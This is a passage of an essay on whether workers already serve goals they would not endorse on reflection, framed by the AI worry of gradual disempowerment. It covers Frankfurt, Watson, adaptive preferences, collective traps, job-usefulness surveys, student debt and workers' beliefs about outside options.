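# Do people already pursue goals they do not endorse? Work, institutions, markets and the gradual loss of human control

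## What it means to pursue a goal one does not endorse

Most adults spend a large part of their waking lives on goals that somebody else chose. An employer sets a sales target, a ministry sets an exam, or a competitor cuts a price, and people arrange their days around it. Philosophers have long asked when a person in this position still acts on her own will, and economists have asked when such arrangements leave people better off. AI researchers have a related worry, called gradual disempowerment, that AI could replace people step by step and so end their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. If people already work for goals they would reject on reflection, they may have begun to lose that influence before AI arrived.

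Here, a goal is the end that a person's activity in fact serves, whoever set it. A value is what a person cares about for its own sake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats values as guiding principles that hold across situations, unlike a preference that shows up only on one occasion. To endorse a goal is to approve of it after informed reflection, with realistic alternatives in view. Goal drift is a growing gap between the goals that people's activity serves and the goals they endorse. A gap that had stayed the same for two centuries would be regrettable, but it would not count as drift.

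### Wanting to have the desires one has

The idea of endorsement owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or be rid of another desire a second-order desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he reserves the word "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person who wants a particular desire to be her will has a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

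Frankfurt's best-known example is of three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving, fights it and always loses. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never asks whether he wants it. The third is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire that he wants not to act on.

Suppose a worker at a firm that sells short-term, high-interest loans acts on most afternoons from a desire to close one more sale. On Frankfurt's account, the question is whether she wants that desire to move her.

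That is a good start, but it counts too many goals as endorsed. Frankfurt concedes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. He also holds that the happy addict takes the drug of his own free will even if someone else deliberately made him an addict. By the same reasoning, a firm could train its staff to love selling, and they would count as endorsing that goal.

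Gary Watson raised a different objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is itself only a desire, so Frankfurt needs to explain why it represents the person's own view any more than her other desires do. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series of ever higher desires, but Watson finds this answer arbitrary. He instead distinguishes desiring a thing from thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would, when calm and honest with herself, set out as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out system of this kind.

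The definition of endorsement above takes from Frankfurt the idea that people reflect on their own motives, and from Watson the idea that they do so when calm. It also requires that they have information and realistic alternatives, which addresses the case of a person whom someone else deliberately made an addict.

### Working for the wage

Suppose the loan seller does the job only to pay her rent. She would stop pursuing the firm's targets if a garden centre offered her better pay.

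Adam Smith described this kind of arrangement in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The butcher, the brewer and the baker provide people's dinner because it is in their own interest. In every bargain, Smith writes, each party offers what the other wants in return for what he wants himself. The baker serves his neighbours' ends by pursuing his own, even if he does not care whether they eat. They do the same for him, and neither side is worse off. Smith traces the resulting prosperity, which nobody had to plan, to a general human readiness to trade.

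Endorsing a goal requires only approving of it, not being devoted to it. A baker who gets up at four for the money would presumably approve of people having bread if he thought about it, so his work is not goal drift.

Smith's reasoning covers only people who enter a bargain knowing roughly what they will get. If borrowers understand the terms and use the loans to get through a bad month, the loan seller is in the same position as the baker. If many borrowers misjudge what a loan will cost them, and she would condemn that on reflection, then her work serves a goal she does not endorse. Her reason for working is the same in both cases. The effect of the loans on borrowers and her judgement of it differ, so we learn almost nothing about drift by counting people who work "just for the money". She can also approve of taking the job, as the best one on offer, and still reject its purpose.

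### Caught in a collective trap

Suppose next that the firm ranks its sellers every month and dismisses the lowest. A seller can raise her figures by persuading borrowers who cannot repay to take out a new loan to cover the old one. None of the sellers likes doing this, but anyone who stops alone drops to the bottom of the ranking, so they all carry on. In a collective trap like this, each person takes part because others do, though most would prefer that nobody did.

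Four economists gave the idea a precise form for consumer products. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, liken it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. Write *u*(*x*, *X*) for a person's utility, where *x* is 1 if she takes part and 0 if she does not, and *X* is the share of other people who take part. Set *u*(0, 0), her utility when nobody takes part, to zero. Leaving prices aside, there are two ways to ask what the practice is worth to her:

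- Given that others take part, her own participation is worth *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*).
- The existence of the practice is worth *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which is simply *u*(1, *X*).

The seller is in a trap when the first quantity is positive and the second is negative. Suppose everyone else is pushing repeat loans, and she ends up at −4 if she does the same and at −10 if she refuses. She gains 6 by joining in, but she is still 4 worse off than if the practice had never started. An observer who watched only her choices would record the gain of 6 and conclude that the practice suits her.

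She is somewhat like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but she goes along because other people's conduct means she would lose out by refusing, not because of an inner compulsion. An agreement among the sellers might free her from this situation, but reflecting on her own desires will not.

### Coming to hold the firm's goal as one's own

After some years, the seller may come to judge a week by the number of loans she sold, recommend the product to her cousins, and say, if asked, that selling is what she cares about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes one way this can happen, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a value comes to dominate a person's reasoning.

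Her position is the hardest to assess. She feels no pressure and passes Frankfurt's test as easily as the happy addict does. The goal she serves now appears to match the goals she approves of, because what she approves of has changed. Whether she fully endorses the firm's goal depends on what she would think if she knew how the loans affect borrowers, how her own view formed, and what else she could be doing. This kind of drift would leave few signs of discontent, so people could easily miss it or allege it without evidence.

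### Four tests of endorsement

Nobody can observe informed reflection directly. Researchers have to infer it, and there are four main ways to try.

**Stated approval.** The easiest method is to ask people whether they approve of what their work is for. The main reason to distrust their answers is that people may have adaptive preferences, meaning that they want less because little is available. The political theorist Jon Elster, in the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016; the book first appeared in 1983), begins with La Fontaine's fable of the starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster is criticizing the utilitarian view that an arrangement is good if it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced that he could not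 have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. If people's wants adapted without limit, anything would satisfy them, and their satisfaction could not guide decisions.

If the loan seller lives in a town with three employers and says the work suits her, her answer may reflect her lack of other options as much as the work itself. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made a related point. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper on young people who turned down higher education, both hold that hardship distorts people's assessments of their own well-being, and would consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

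This argument can be abused to dismiss any contented person's testimony as adaptation. A school-leaver who says that university is not for her may have stopped wanting what she could not have, or she may simply prefer to repair motorcycles. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the agent's own appraisal of a preference separates the good ones from the bad. This reply is convincing when a person can see that she has adapted and is content to have done so. It is less convincing when the adjustment happened, in Elster's phrase, "behind his back", because the same process may have shaped the appraisal. Stated approval is therefore weak evidence of endorsement, especially where people have few alternatives. Stated disapproval is stronger evidence that a person does not endorse a goal, since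 adaptation pushes people towards approval.

We can also look at what people choose when a constraint is lifted, such as when they get more money or a new opportunity. If the fox eats the grapes once somebody lowers the branch, he never sincerely despised them. The seller had little attachment to selling loans if she moves to the garden centre as soon as it matches her pay.

The result is hard to interpret. A baker who wins the lottery may close the bakery to go fishing and still think it good that people have bread. Leaving shows that a person prefers something else, but not that they reject what they left. Staying is also ambiguous, because habits and wants that people formed under a constraint can outlast it. And lifting a constraint for one person leaves a collective trap in place, because everyone else carries on as before.

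**Payment to abolish the activity for everyone.** Bursztyn and colleagues tested for the trap directly, on TikTok and Instagram, with more than 1,000 students at US colleges. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers would later draw an offer at random and carry it out only for people whose answers implied that they would accept it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to leave on their own. When the deactivation would cover every participating student at their university, themselves included, they were willing to pay $24 on average for it to happen. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave on their own and would pay $6 to have everyone leave. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence among their fellow students.

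So the same person can demand money to give up a product alone and still be willing to pay for everyone to lose it. This undermines the usual assumption that people benefit from what they use, and it does not depend on anyone being irrational. The result may not hold for all users, however. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent for Instagram, chose to enter the deactivation study, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that these people may differ from the rest. Participants put the chance of the mass Instagram deactivation happening at about 45 percent, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. Some might also have been paying out of a general distaste for phones or technology firms. The researchers checked this with map apps, whose existence the students valued positively, so a general dislike of apps is an unlikely explanation.

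What people say they want also differs from what they would pay for. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60 percent who would pay to switch it off on campus. For Instagram, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 percent would pay. The two measures correlate strongly across individuals, and they cover different things, since the payment question concerns only one campus for a month. Still, the share of people found to be in a trap depends a good deal on which question they are asked.

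The test has a further problem when applied to work. Abolishing high-interest loans would cost the seller her wage, so she might refuse to pay anything towards it even if she thinks the trade is bad. The amount she would pay also depends on how much money she has. A fair version of the test would first have to guarantee her an equivalent income.

**Later regret.** Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she later wishes she had guarded against it. Regret is evidence that this has happened. Some of the AI users whom Sharma and colleagues studied sent personal messages that an assistant had drafted and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly. Regret also comes only after the years have gone, and those whose values changed most thoroughly may never feel it. Nguyen observes that in wholesale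 cases of value capture people come to describe and report their values differently, which makes both regret and stated approval weaker evidence.

### When a change of values is a loss

People's values change all the time, and this is usually not a problem. At forty, the seller disagrees with the view of loans she held at twenty-five. There is no neutral standpoint from which to decide which view is right. Watson argues that a person can disown one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set that she keeps. At either age, the seller would judge by what she cared about at the time.

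Looking at how the change came about is more promising. The fox goes wrong partly because he is mistaken about the grapes. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Giving up a desire while knowing the facts is different from talking oneself into a falsehood, so a false belief at the root of a change counts against the change.

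A person can endorse a goal that came from someone else. Most people get their first values from parents, teachers and friends, and Nguyen does not count it as value capture when a person adjusts such a value to her own character and circumstances. He objects to people adopting values exactly as they find them. He also holds that consent does not remove the problem, since people often accept a ready-made value willingly to avoid the work of deliberation.

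A change in behaviour is not a loss by itself, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She has lost a skill, but she can see the world accurately, judge it and act on her values as well as before. It would be different if she had lost the ability to notice what matters to her.

These points suggest a working standard for when a change of values counts as learning. The person must be able to give reasons for the change that her earlier self would have recognised as relevant, and she must still hold the new values after finding out how she came to them. If the seller spent years talking to borrowers and concluded that most of them would otherwise have gone to an illegal lender, she has learned something, even if one disagrees with her conclusion. If she stopped thinking about borrowers because nobody around her discussed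 anything but the sales board, and she would be dismayed to have this pointed out, the change is a loss.

The standard will not settle every case. Some things seem worthwhile only to people who already care about them. Watson's example is tobacco, which looks like madness to anyone who has never craved it. An earlier self who lacks the relevant experience is a poor judge of the later one, and parents or religious converts could fairly say this of their own earlier selves. Perhaps nobody can judge changes of that sort.

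### Two questions

Two questions remain open. The first is how many people serve goals that they would reject on informed reflection, and whether their number is growing. The second is whether this goal drift leads to a loss of control over the future. Answering the first does not answer the second. Millions of people could dislike what their work is for and still, together, keep the power to change it, because firms and governments cannot run without them. People could also lose that power while approving of each change that took it away.

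## How many workers see no worth in what their work produces

One way to estimate how many people serve goals they would reject is to ask workers whether their job does any good. Researchers have asked workers in dozens of countries versions of this question since 1989. The share who say their job is useless ranges from about 5 to 37 percent, and much of that variation seems to come from the wording of the question.

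### The claim about "bullshit jobs"

The anthropologist David Graeber started the current debate with a 2013 essay in the magazine STRIKE!, which argued that huge numbers of people in Europe and North America spend their working lives on tasks they secretly think unnecessary. In 2015, after lines from the essay appeared on signs along London commuters' routes, the polling company YouGov asked British workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said yes, 37 percent said no and 13 percent were unsure. Workplace Insight, a trade publication, puts the sample at just over 900 workers. In the United States, YouGov's *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015) reported that 24 percent said no and 63 percent said yes.

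Graeber then wrote a book on the subject and used the British poll as his main statistical support. He defines a bullshit job as paid work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, though she feels obliged to pretend otherwise. The definition therefore covers harmful jobs as well as pointless ones. The loan seller would qualify if she privately thought the loans ruined people. Graeber held that nobody can measure social value objectively, so we should take workers' word for whether their jobs have any.

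Graeber's own estimates went well beyond what workers had said. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he claims that "more than half of working hours in American offices are spent on bullshit", based on a survey in which office workers reported how much time they spent on email, administrative tasks and wasteful meetings. He also added jobs that exist to support bullshit jobs, presumably such as cleaning a lobbyist's office.

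Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021) object in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* that both steps break Graeber's own rule of trusting the worker. People who report spending an hour on email have not said that the hour was pointless. A cleaner who thinks her work is useless is already among the 37 percent, and if she thinks it is useful, Graeber is overruling her. These objections seem logically sound to me, and they leave the 37 percent as the only part of his estimate based on workers' judgements of their own jobs.

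### Three larger surveys

*Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, uses data from the International Social Survey Program, in which about 100,000 workers in 47 countries answered the same questions about work across four rounds. Respondents said how far they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". In the 2015 round, which covered more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 8 percent disagreed, 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and close to 75 percent agreed.

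Eleven percent of workers in business thought their job socially useless, compared with 3 percent in the public sector. The share was close to zero among firefighters, health workers and teachers, but above 14 percent among finance managers and people in sales, marketing and public relations. Economists were also among the twenty occupations with the highest shares. Managers were no more likely than their staff to call their own jobs useless.

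Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, which is conducted through interviews in people's homes. They looked at employees in the 28 countries then in the EU, nearly 30,000 of them in 2015. They counted a job as useless if its holder "rarely" or "never" had "the feeling of doing useful work", and only 4.8 percent of employees fit that definition.

Simon Walo, a sociologist in Zurich, found a much higher figure for the United States. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, he analysed a 2015 survey that asked 1,811 workers how often they felt that their work was useful and that it did some good for the people around them and for society. About 19 percent answered "never" or "rarely", just below the 20 to 50 percent that Graeber says he had in mind when he began.

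Goal drift is a growing gap, so the trend matters as much as the level. Judging by two studies, the share of workers who see their jobs as useless did not grow in the decades before 2015, although Graeber thought useless jobs were multiplying fast. Dur and van Lent found 6 percent in 1989, 10 percent in 1997, 6 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2015, with higher shares in recessions and no long-run trend. Soffia and colleagues report a fall from 7.8 percent in 2005 to 5.5 percent in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2015, but the counts in their table give 7.2 percent for 2005, which makes the fall a little smaller.

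### Why the figures differ

Several surveys covered British workers in 2015, so their results can be compared. YouGov found that 37 percent thought their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. In the data that Dur and van Lent used, 10 percent disagreed that their job was useful to society. Fabian Dekker used the European survey's item "I doubt the importance of my work" and on that basis counted 9 percent of British jobs as bullshit. Soffia and colleagues used the item about feeling that one does useful work and got 5.6 percent for Britain and Ireland together. The jobs were much the same each time, so most of the variation must come from how the researchers asked.

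| Survey, all from 2015 | What workers judged | Answers that count as "useless" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | No | 37% |
| YouGov, United States | The same | No | 24% |
| Walo, as reported by the University of Zurich, United States | How often work gives a feeling of positive impact on community and society, and of doing useful work | Never, rarely | 19% |
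| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries | "My job is useful to society" | Disagree, strongly disagree | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, 28 EU countries | How often they have "the feeling of doing useful work" | Never, rarely | 4.8% |

The surveys differ mainly in how much good a job has to do to count as useful. A van driver who delivers garden furniture may feel useful to his customers without believing that he contributes to the world. Robert Dur gives roughly this explanation in Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?*. Walo's respondents had to judge their usefulness to society and their community, whereas the European question did not specify who the work was useful to.

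The answers on offer also affect the results. YouGov's respondents could answer yes, no or don't know. Dur and van Lent's could also take a middle position, and 17 percent did. If half of that group had instead said no, the share of jobs counted as useless would have doubled. Soffia and colleagues counted "sometimes" as useful, so their 4.8 percent excludes people who only sometimes feel useful.

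Survey method may also explain part of the gap, but it is probably not the main reason. The low European figure came from home visits and Walo's came from an online panel, and people may be more candid online than with an interviewer at home. But when Zhou, Davies and colleagues asked 5,465 British and Northern Irish workers the European question in 2023 and 2024, for *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, roughly half responded online, and only 5 percent of the whole sample answered "rarely" or "never".

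The 37 percent figure is too high as a count of people pursuing goals they do not endorse. The baker might well tell YouGov that he makes no meaningful contribution to the world and still approve of people having bread. I put more weight on the lower figures as a count of people who think their work does no good, though the European survey sets a very easy standard.

### Whether the job or the boss is to blame

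Graeber tried to explain why useless jobs exist with a theory he called managerial feudalism. He argued that since the 1970s the rich have increasingly made their money through finance, by appropriating wealth instead of producing it. Like feudal lords, they spend some of it on retainers who protect their power and prestige, and who acquire retainers of their own. Automation frees people for these roles, and student debt forces young graduates to accept them. If he is right, useless jobs should be most common in finance, law, administration and management, and among indebted graduates. Cleaners, refuse collectors and other manual workers would know that their work matters, even if their jobs are bad.

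Soffia and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Graeber's prediction in Europe. The highest shares of workers who rarely or never felt useful were among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport (15.2 percent) and assemblers (11.8 percent). Refuse workers and others in elementary jobs (9.7 percent) and cleaners (8.1 percent) were also well above average. The share was 1.9 percent among business and administration professionals and even lower among legal professionals. Sales workers, at 7.7 percent, were one of the few groups that fitted the prediction. Among British workers under 30, 14.6 percent of non-graduates felt useless, about twice the share among graduates.

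Their alternative draws on Karl Marx's idea of alienation, which holds that work under capitalism frustrates people's need to develop and use their abilities. They examined how nearly 60 job features related to the feeling of doing useful work. Having a boss who respects the worker as a person had the closest link, followed by being able to apply one's own ideas, having a boss who encourages one's development, and having enough time to do the job. They conclude that bad management can keep people from seeing that their work is valuable.

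Walo's study was partly a reply to this. He compared workers who had similar amounts of routine, autonomy and good management, and found that occupation still made a difference. People in sales and in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to find their jobs socially useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely, and office assistants 1.6 times. Love notes that law was the only occupation on Graeber's list that did not show the effect.

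I don't think either side has ruled out the other. The largest correlation that Soffia and colleagues report is a modest 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. The cause could also run in either direction, since someone who thinks her work is pointless may find her boss harder to like. Dur and van Lent found no link between countries' management quality and the share of useless jobs, but they could compare only manufacturing in fourteen countries. Soffia and colleagues reply that national averages are a poor substitute for data on individual workplaces. Walo's raw figures also support Graeber's theory less than Walo's adjusted figures do. Dolan (2023), in *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory*, reports that the highest share of useless jobs, 31.7 percent, was in transportation and material moving, although Graeber counted bus drivers and manual labourers among the plainly useful.

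Part of the disagreement may again come from how the questions are worded. A worker whose boss ignores her may well lose "the feeling of doing useful work", whatever the work is for. A question about community and society, by contrast, directs her attention to what the work produces. Walo told Love that he accepts the earlier results and thinks several explanations are true at once.

Soffia and colleagues also suggest that the share of workers who feel their work is useless has fallen because manual occupations have shrunk. That seems wrong on their own figures. If each of the seven broad occupational groups in their table had kept its 2005 rate, the change in the mix of jobs by 2015 would have lowered the overall share by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the fall happened within the groups, especially in service and sales work, where the share went from 10.4 to 5.5 percent.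 Better treatment at work could explain that, but so could several other things.

The answer matters for goal drift because people can call their work useless without rejecting its goal. A refuse collector whose supervisor treats him with contempt may say his work feels useless, but he presumably approves of clean streets. If most cases are like his, the surveys overstate how many people reject the goal of their work. A well-treated sales agent who doubts that anyone needs the product is much closer to rejecting it.

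### Figures from recent years

Newer surveys have not changed these findings much. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, an overview published in 2026 and based on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries, reports that more than 80 percent of workers in the EU find their work useful. This figure can't be compared with the 4.8 percent for 2015 because it doesn't show how many of the rest rarely or never feel useful. Eurofound also reports that workers have become less able to apply their own ideas and to influence how their workplace organises its work. If alienation is the main reason people feel their work is useless, these changes should increase the share who feel that way.

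YouGov's *Meaningful Jobs* (2025) found that 20 percent of US workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, down from 24 percent ten years earlier. The fall may be noise, because the margin of error was 3.9 points for the full sample of 1,122 adults and would be wider for the workers among them. Workers whose jobs involved no email or meetings were the least likely to call their jobs meaningful, at 53 percent, compared with 64 percent of those who spent half or more of their time on email or meetings. This counts against the idea that people feel most useless in office work.

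A later and much larger British poll gives Graeber more support. Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless'* reports that 33 percent of workers in a YouGov poll of 5,889 people saw no meaningful contribution in their job. The share was 53 percent in financial services, so most workers there doubted the worth of their work, at least on this demanding wording. But the share was also 53 percent in retail, where Graeber counted front-line work as useful. It was 13 percent in medical and health services. In another British poll, YouGov found that 26 percent of workers thought their job lacked meaning, and only 9 percent called it "not meaningful at all".

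### Whether people would work without needing the money

Since 1973, the General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans whether they would go on working or stop if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. In 1973, 69 percent said they would go on working, compared with 77 percent in 1980 and 72 percent in 2018. The share then dropped to 62 percent in 2021, the lowest in the series, and was 65 percent in 2022 and 2024. These percentages are based on unweighted counts from the GSS's *richwork* table and exclude people who gave no answer.

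The drop may not mean that Americans have come to like their jobs less since the pandemic. The share was also 65 percent in 1974 and 66 percent in 1994. Web responses appear in the table only from 2021, so part of the change may come from the switch in method. The share also differs between countries. In a comparison by Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, with surveys from 1987 to 1993, 39 percent of West Germans and 64 percent of Japanese would have gone on working. Japan's share was still 62 percent in 2013, according to the institute's *If had enough money, still work?*.

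The question lifts a constraint only hypothetically, but as a test of endorsement it has the same weakness as actually lifting one, since people may give up work whose purpose they approve of. It can also mislead in the other direction, because the loan seller who would leave her firm to grow plants for a living counts as wanting to continue working. The answers therefore show how attached people are to working, and very little about whether they approve of what their present job is for. Experiments that give people unconditional cash are a better guide to what they would actually do.

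### Useful work that its holder rejects

Usefulness and endorsement differ most clearly in jobs that achieve their purpose but do harm. Zhou and colleagues give the example of developing deepfake technology to spread misinformation. The work may call for skill, autonomy and creativity and give a person real satisfaction, yet few people would think it worthwhile. The loan seller is a less extreme case. Her customers want the money and thank her for it, so she could honestly report feeling useful most of the time, and the European figures would then include her among workers with useful jobs. She could still believe that the trade as a whole leaves borrowers worse off and that the country would be better without it.

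People also have reasons to think well of their own work. It is unpleasant to believe that your job is worthless, and most people would rather not admit it to a stranger. There is a hint of this in the American YouGov poll, where 62 percent of workers said their own job made a meaningful contribution to the world. If they are right, most jobs do, but only 43 percent of Americans said that most or all jobs in the country do. The comparison is rough, since the second group includes people without jobs, but the result is what we would expect if people judge their own work more kindly than other people's.

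Dur and van Lent's figures raise a similar doubt. In their survey, 77 percent of workers said it was important to them to have a job that is useful to society. About 5 percent of these workers considered their own job useless, compared with about 17 percent of the rest. Dur and van Lent suggest that people who care less about usefulness end up in less useful jobs. But the figures could look the same if workers who cannot find a useful job stop caring whether they have one, like Elster's fox. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two explanations. Older workers are also much less likely than younger ones to call their jobs useless. They may have found better jobs, those in useless jobs may have retired early, or they may have come to accept the jobs they have.

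In the 2015 round, about 4 percent of all workers said that their job was useless to society and that having a useful job mattered to them. Their job satisfaction was nearly half a standard deviation lower than that of similar workers, about the same difference that job security makes. They were also less proud of their work and more likely to say that they would change it given the chance. Higher pay did not seem to make up for any of this, since the gap hardly changed when Dur and van Lent accounted for wages.

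Workers who see no worth in what their work produces come closest to serving a goal they do not endorse, and many of them expect to stay in their jobs. In YouGov's British poll, 53 percent of those who said their job made no meaningful contribution thought they were unlikely to change jobs within a year. In its American poll ten years later, 37 percent of such workers thought it would be very hard to find another job that paid as well, compared with 18 percent of those who thought their job was meaningful.

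## How the range of available jobs changes which goals people serve

Some people who reject the purpose of their work stay because they have nothing better to go to. Economists call a worker's best alternative to a job her outside option. They also expect a job with a drawback to pay more than a similar job without one, because fewer people want it. Workers accept drawbacks such as danger, night shifts or a purpose they object to in return for this extra pay, which is called a compensating wage differential.

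Adam Smith argued that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because people looked down on making a living that way (quoted in Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024, *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*). If the prejudice faded, he argued, more people would apply and the pay would fall.

In the simplest version, a worker chooses between an acceptable job and an objectionable one. Her distaste for the objectionable job is measured as the extra pay per year that would just make up for doing it. She takes the objectionable job if its extra pay exceeds her distaste. She also takes it if it pays as much as she must earn and no acceptable job does.

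Suppose the garden centre offers the loan seller $50,000 a year, the loan firm offers $60,000, and she would give up $15,000 a year to avoid selling loans. The loan job is then worth only $45,000 to her, so she refuses it. But if she has debt repayments that require her to earn at least $55,000, the garden centre no longer pays enough, and she has to take the loan job although she would rather have the other. She can leave if a plant nursery offers her $56,000 for work she approves of, or if she pays off enough of the debt.

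Her distaste for the loan job is equivalent to $15,000 in pay, but while she was in debt she took the job for only $10,000 more than the garden centre paid. Anyone who saw only that choice would wrongly infer that her distaste was below $10,000.

Schneider and colleagues write the rule in a way that separates the job from the person. Worker *i* accepts job *j* if

*w* − *c* − *θᵢ* × *I*(*j*) ≥ *u*

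Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the effort, *I*(*j*) is how immoral people consider the job, *θᵢ* is how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* is the value of her outside option. Two people can make different choices about the same job because one minds immoral work more. A better outside option raises *u*, so an employer must pay more to hire the same person.

Disliking a job is not quite the same as not endorsing its goal. The seller might hate cold calls but have no objection to the loans, or she might think the loans ruin people but not much mind selling them. Wages reflect only what workers mind enough to give up money to avoid, so they may not reflect objections that workers would have to a goal if they thought about it more often.

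### Debt and the choice of career

In *Constrained After College* (2011), Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse tested how student debt affects the jobs graduates take. In the early 2000s, a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants, so some students left with less debt for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Rothstein and Rouse found that debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid "public interest" jobs.

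In standard economic theory, debt should have little effect on which job a graduate takes. If she can borrow against her future earnings, owing $20,000 makes her $20,000 poorer over her whole life. Ignoring interest, that is $500 a year over forty working years, which would rarely change anyone's career. Debt may still affect graduates' choices because they cannot borrow more and so need a high salary straight away, like the seller with her repayments, and they may also dislike owing money.

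*Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) separates the effect of disliking debt from the effect of lacking money. New York University's law school used a lottery to assign some admitted students one of two aid packages. The first was a loan that the school would pay off if the student worked in public interest law. The second covered tuition from the start, but students had to reimburse the school if they did not work in public interest law.

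The two packages had the same monetary value. If tuition came to $100,000, a graduate under either package would owe nothing after going into public interest law and would be $100,000 poorer after joining a corporate firm. The choice rule therefore predicts that both groups would choose the same jobs. But the students with covered tuition went into public interest law more often. Having a debt, even one somebody else had promised to pay, seems to have pushed some students towards better-paid work.

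So people can feel more trapped than their finances make them, and a school can widen their choices without spending more. But it is hard to say which of the two groups chose more freely. Fear of the loan may have kept some students out of careers they would have approved of, while others may have stayed in public interest law to avoid having to reimburse the school. Neither package shows what students would choose without pressure.

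These studies also cover people with unusually good job prospects, and they record which jobs graduates took but not what graduates thought of those jobs. Plenty of corporate lawyers presumably approve of their work. Debt evidently leads some people to serve different goals, but finding out how many of them reject those goals would take a further survey.

The size of the effect outside elite institutions is somewhat uncertain. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Does Debt Affect Career Choice?* points out that several plausible claims about student debt have turned out wrong, including that it seriously deters people from enrolling and that it delays starting a family. Its author says he once spread some of these claims himself. Ryan's *Paying for Law School* uses a survey of law students to argue that debt does influence their career intentions, and recommends the US government's Public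 Service Loan Forgiveness program as the best available remedy. A survey of intentions is weaker evidence than a lottery, though, because students who borrow heavily may want different things from a career than other students do.

### What workers believe about other jobs

The nursery's offer frees the seller only if she knows about it. In 1933 the economist Joan Robinson suggested that workers might fail to move to better-paying firms out of ignorance. Jäger, Roth and colleagues tested this in Germany in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024). In a representative 2019 survey, they asked employees to imagine having to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months, and to estimate how their pay would change.

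The researchers could link 558 respondents to administrative wage records. As a benchmark for each respondent, they used the new wages of coworkers who had left the same firm, been unemployed for at least a short time and then found work elsewhere. These coworkers had probably not left by choice, so their new wages give some idea of what the respondent would earn if she lost her job.

Workers expected other employers to pay about what they already earned, with a median expected change of zero. Where the benchmark implied a change of 10 percent, workers expected about 1 percent on average. Workers in low-paying firms were therefore too pessimistic. Those at a firm about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by around 10 percentage points.

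In a separate online experiment, Jäger and colleagues told randomly chosen German workers what similar workers earned on average. These workers revised their beliefs about their own prospects. A rise of 10 percentage points in the pay they expected elsewhere made them 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they would quit. In the low-paying firms just described, this would mean about 11 percent more people leaving. Jäger and colleagues caution that they recorded only the plans people stated at the end of a survey.

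Some of the workers who told YouGov that their job was meaningless and that they could hardly match its pay elsewhere may therefore have been wrong about the pay. But the same error has the opposite effect on people in well-paid jobs. If the loan firm pays the seller a premium and she assumes that other employers would pay about the same, she will underestimate how much pay she would lose by leaving. Accurate information would then make her less likely to leave. So ignorance about wages can help explain why people stay in badly paid work they object to, but not why they stay when such work pays well.

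Workers also need to know about more than pay. Participants in the experiment did not learn which employers did work they would approve of, and that may be harder to find out than an average wage.

### Money without conditions

A regular cash payment reduces how much a person must earn from work. If the seller received $12,000 a year, she would need only $43,000 in wages to reach her $55,000, so the garden centre's $50,000 would be enough. The rule predicts that she would switch.

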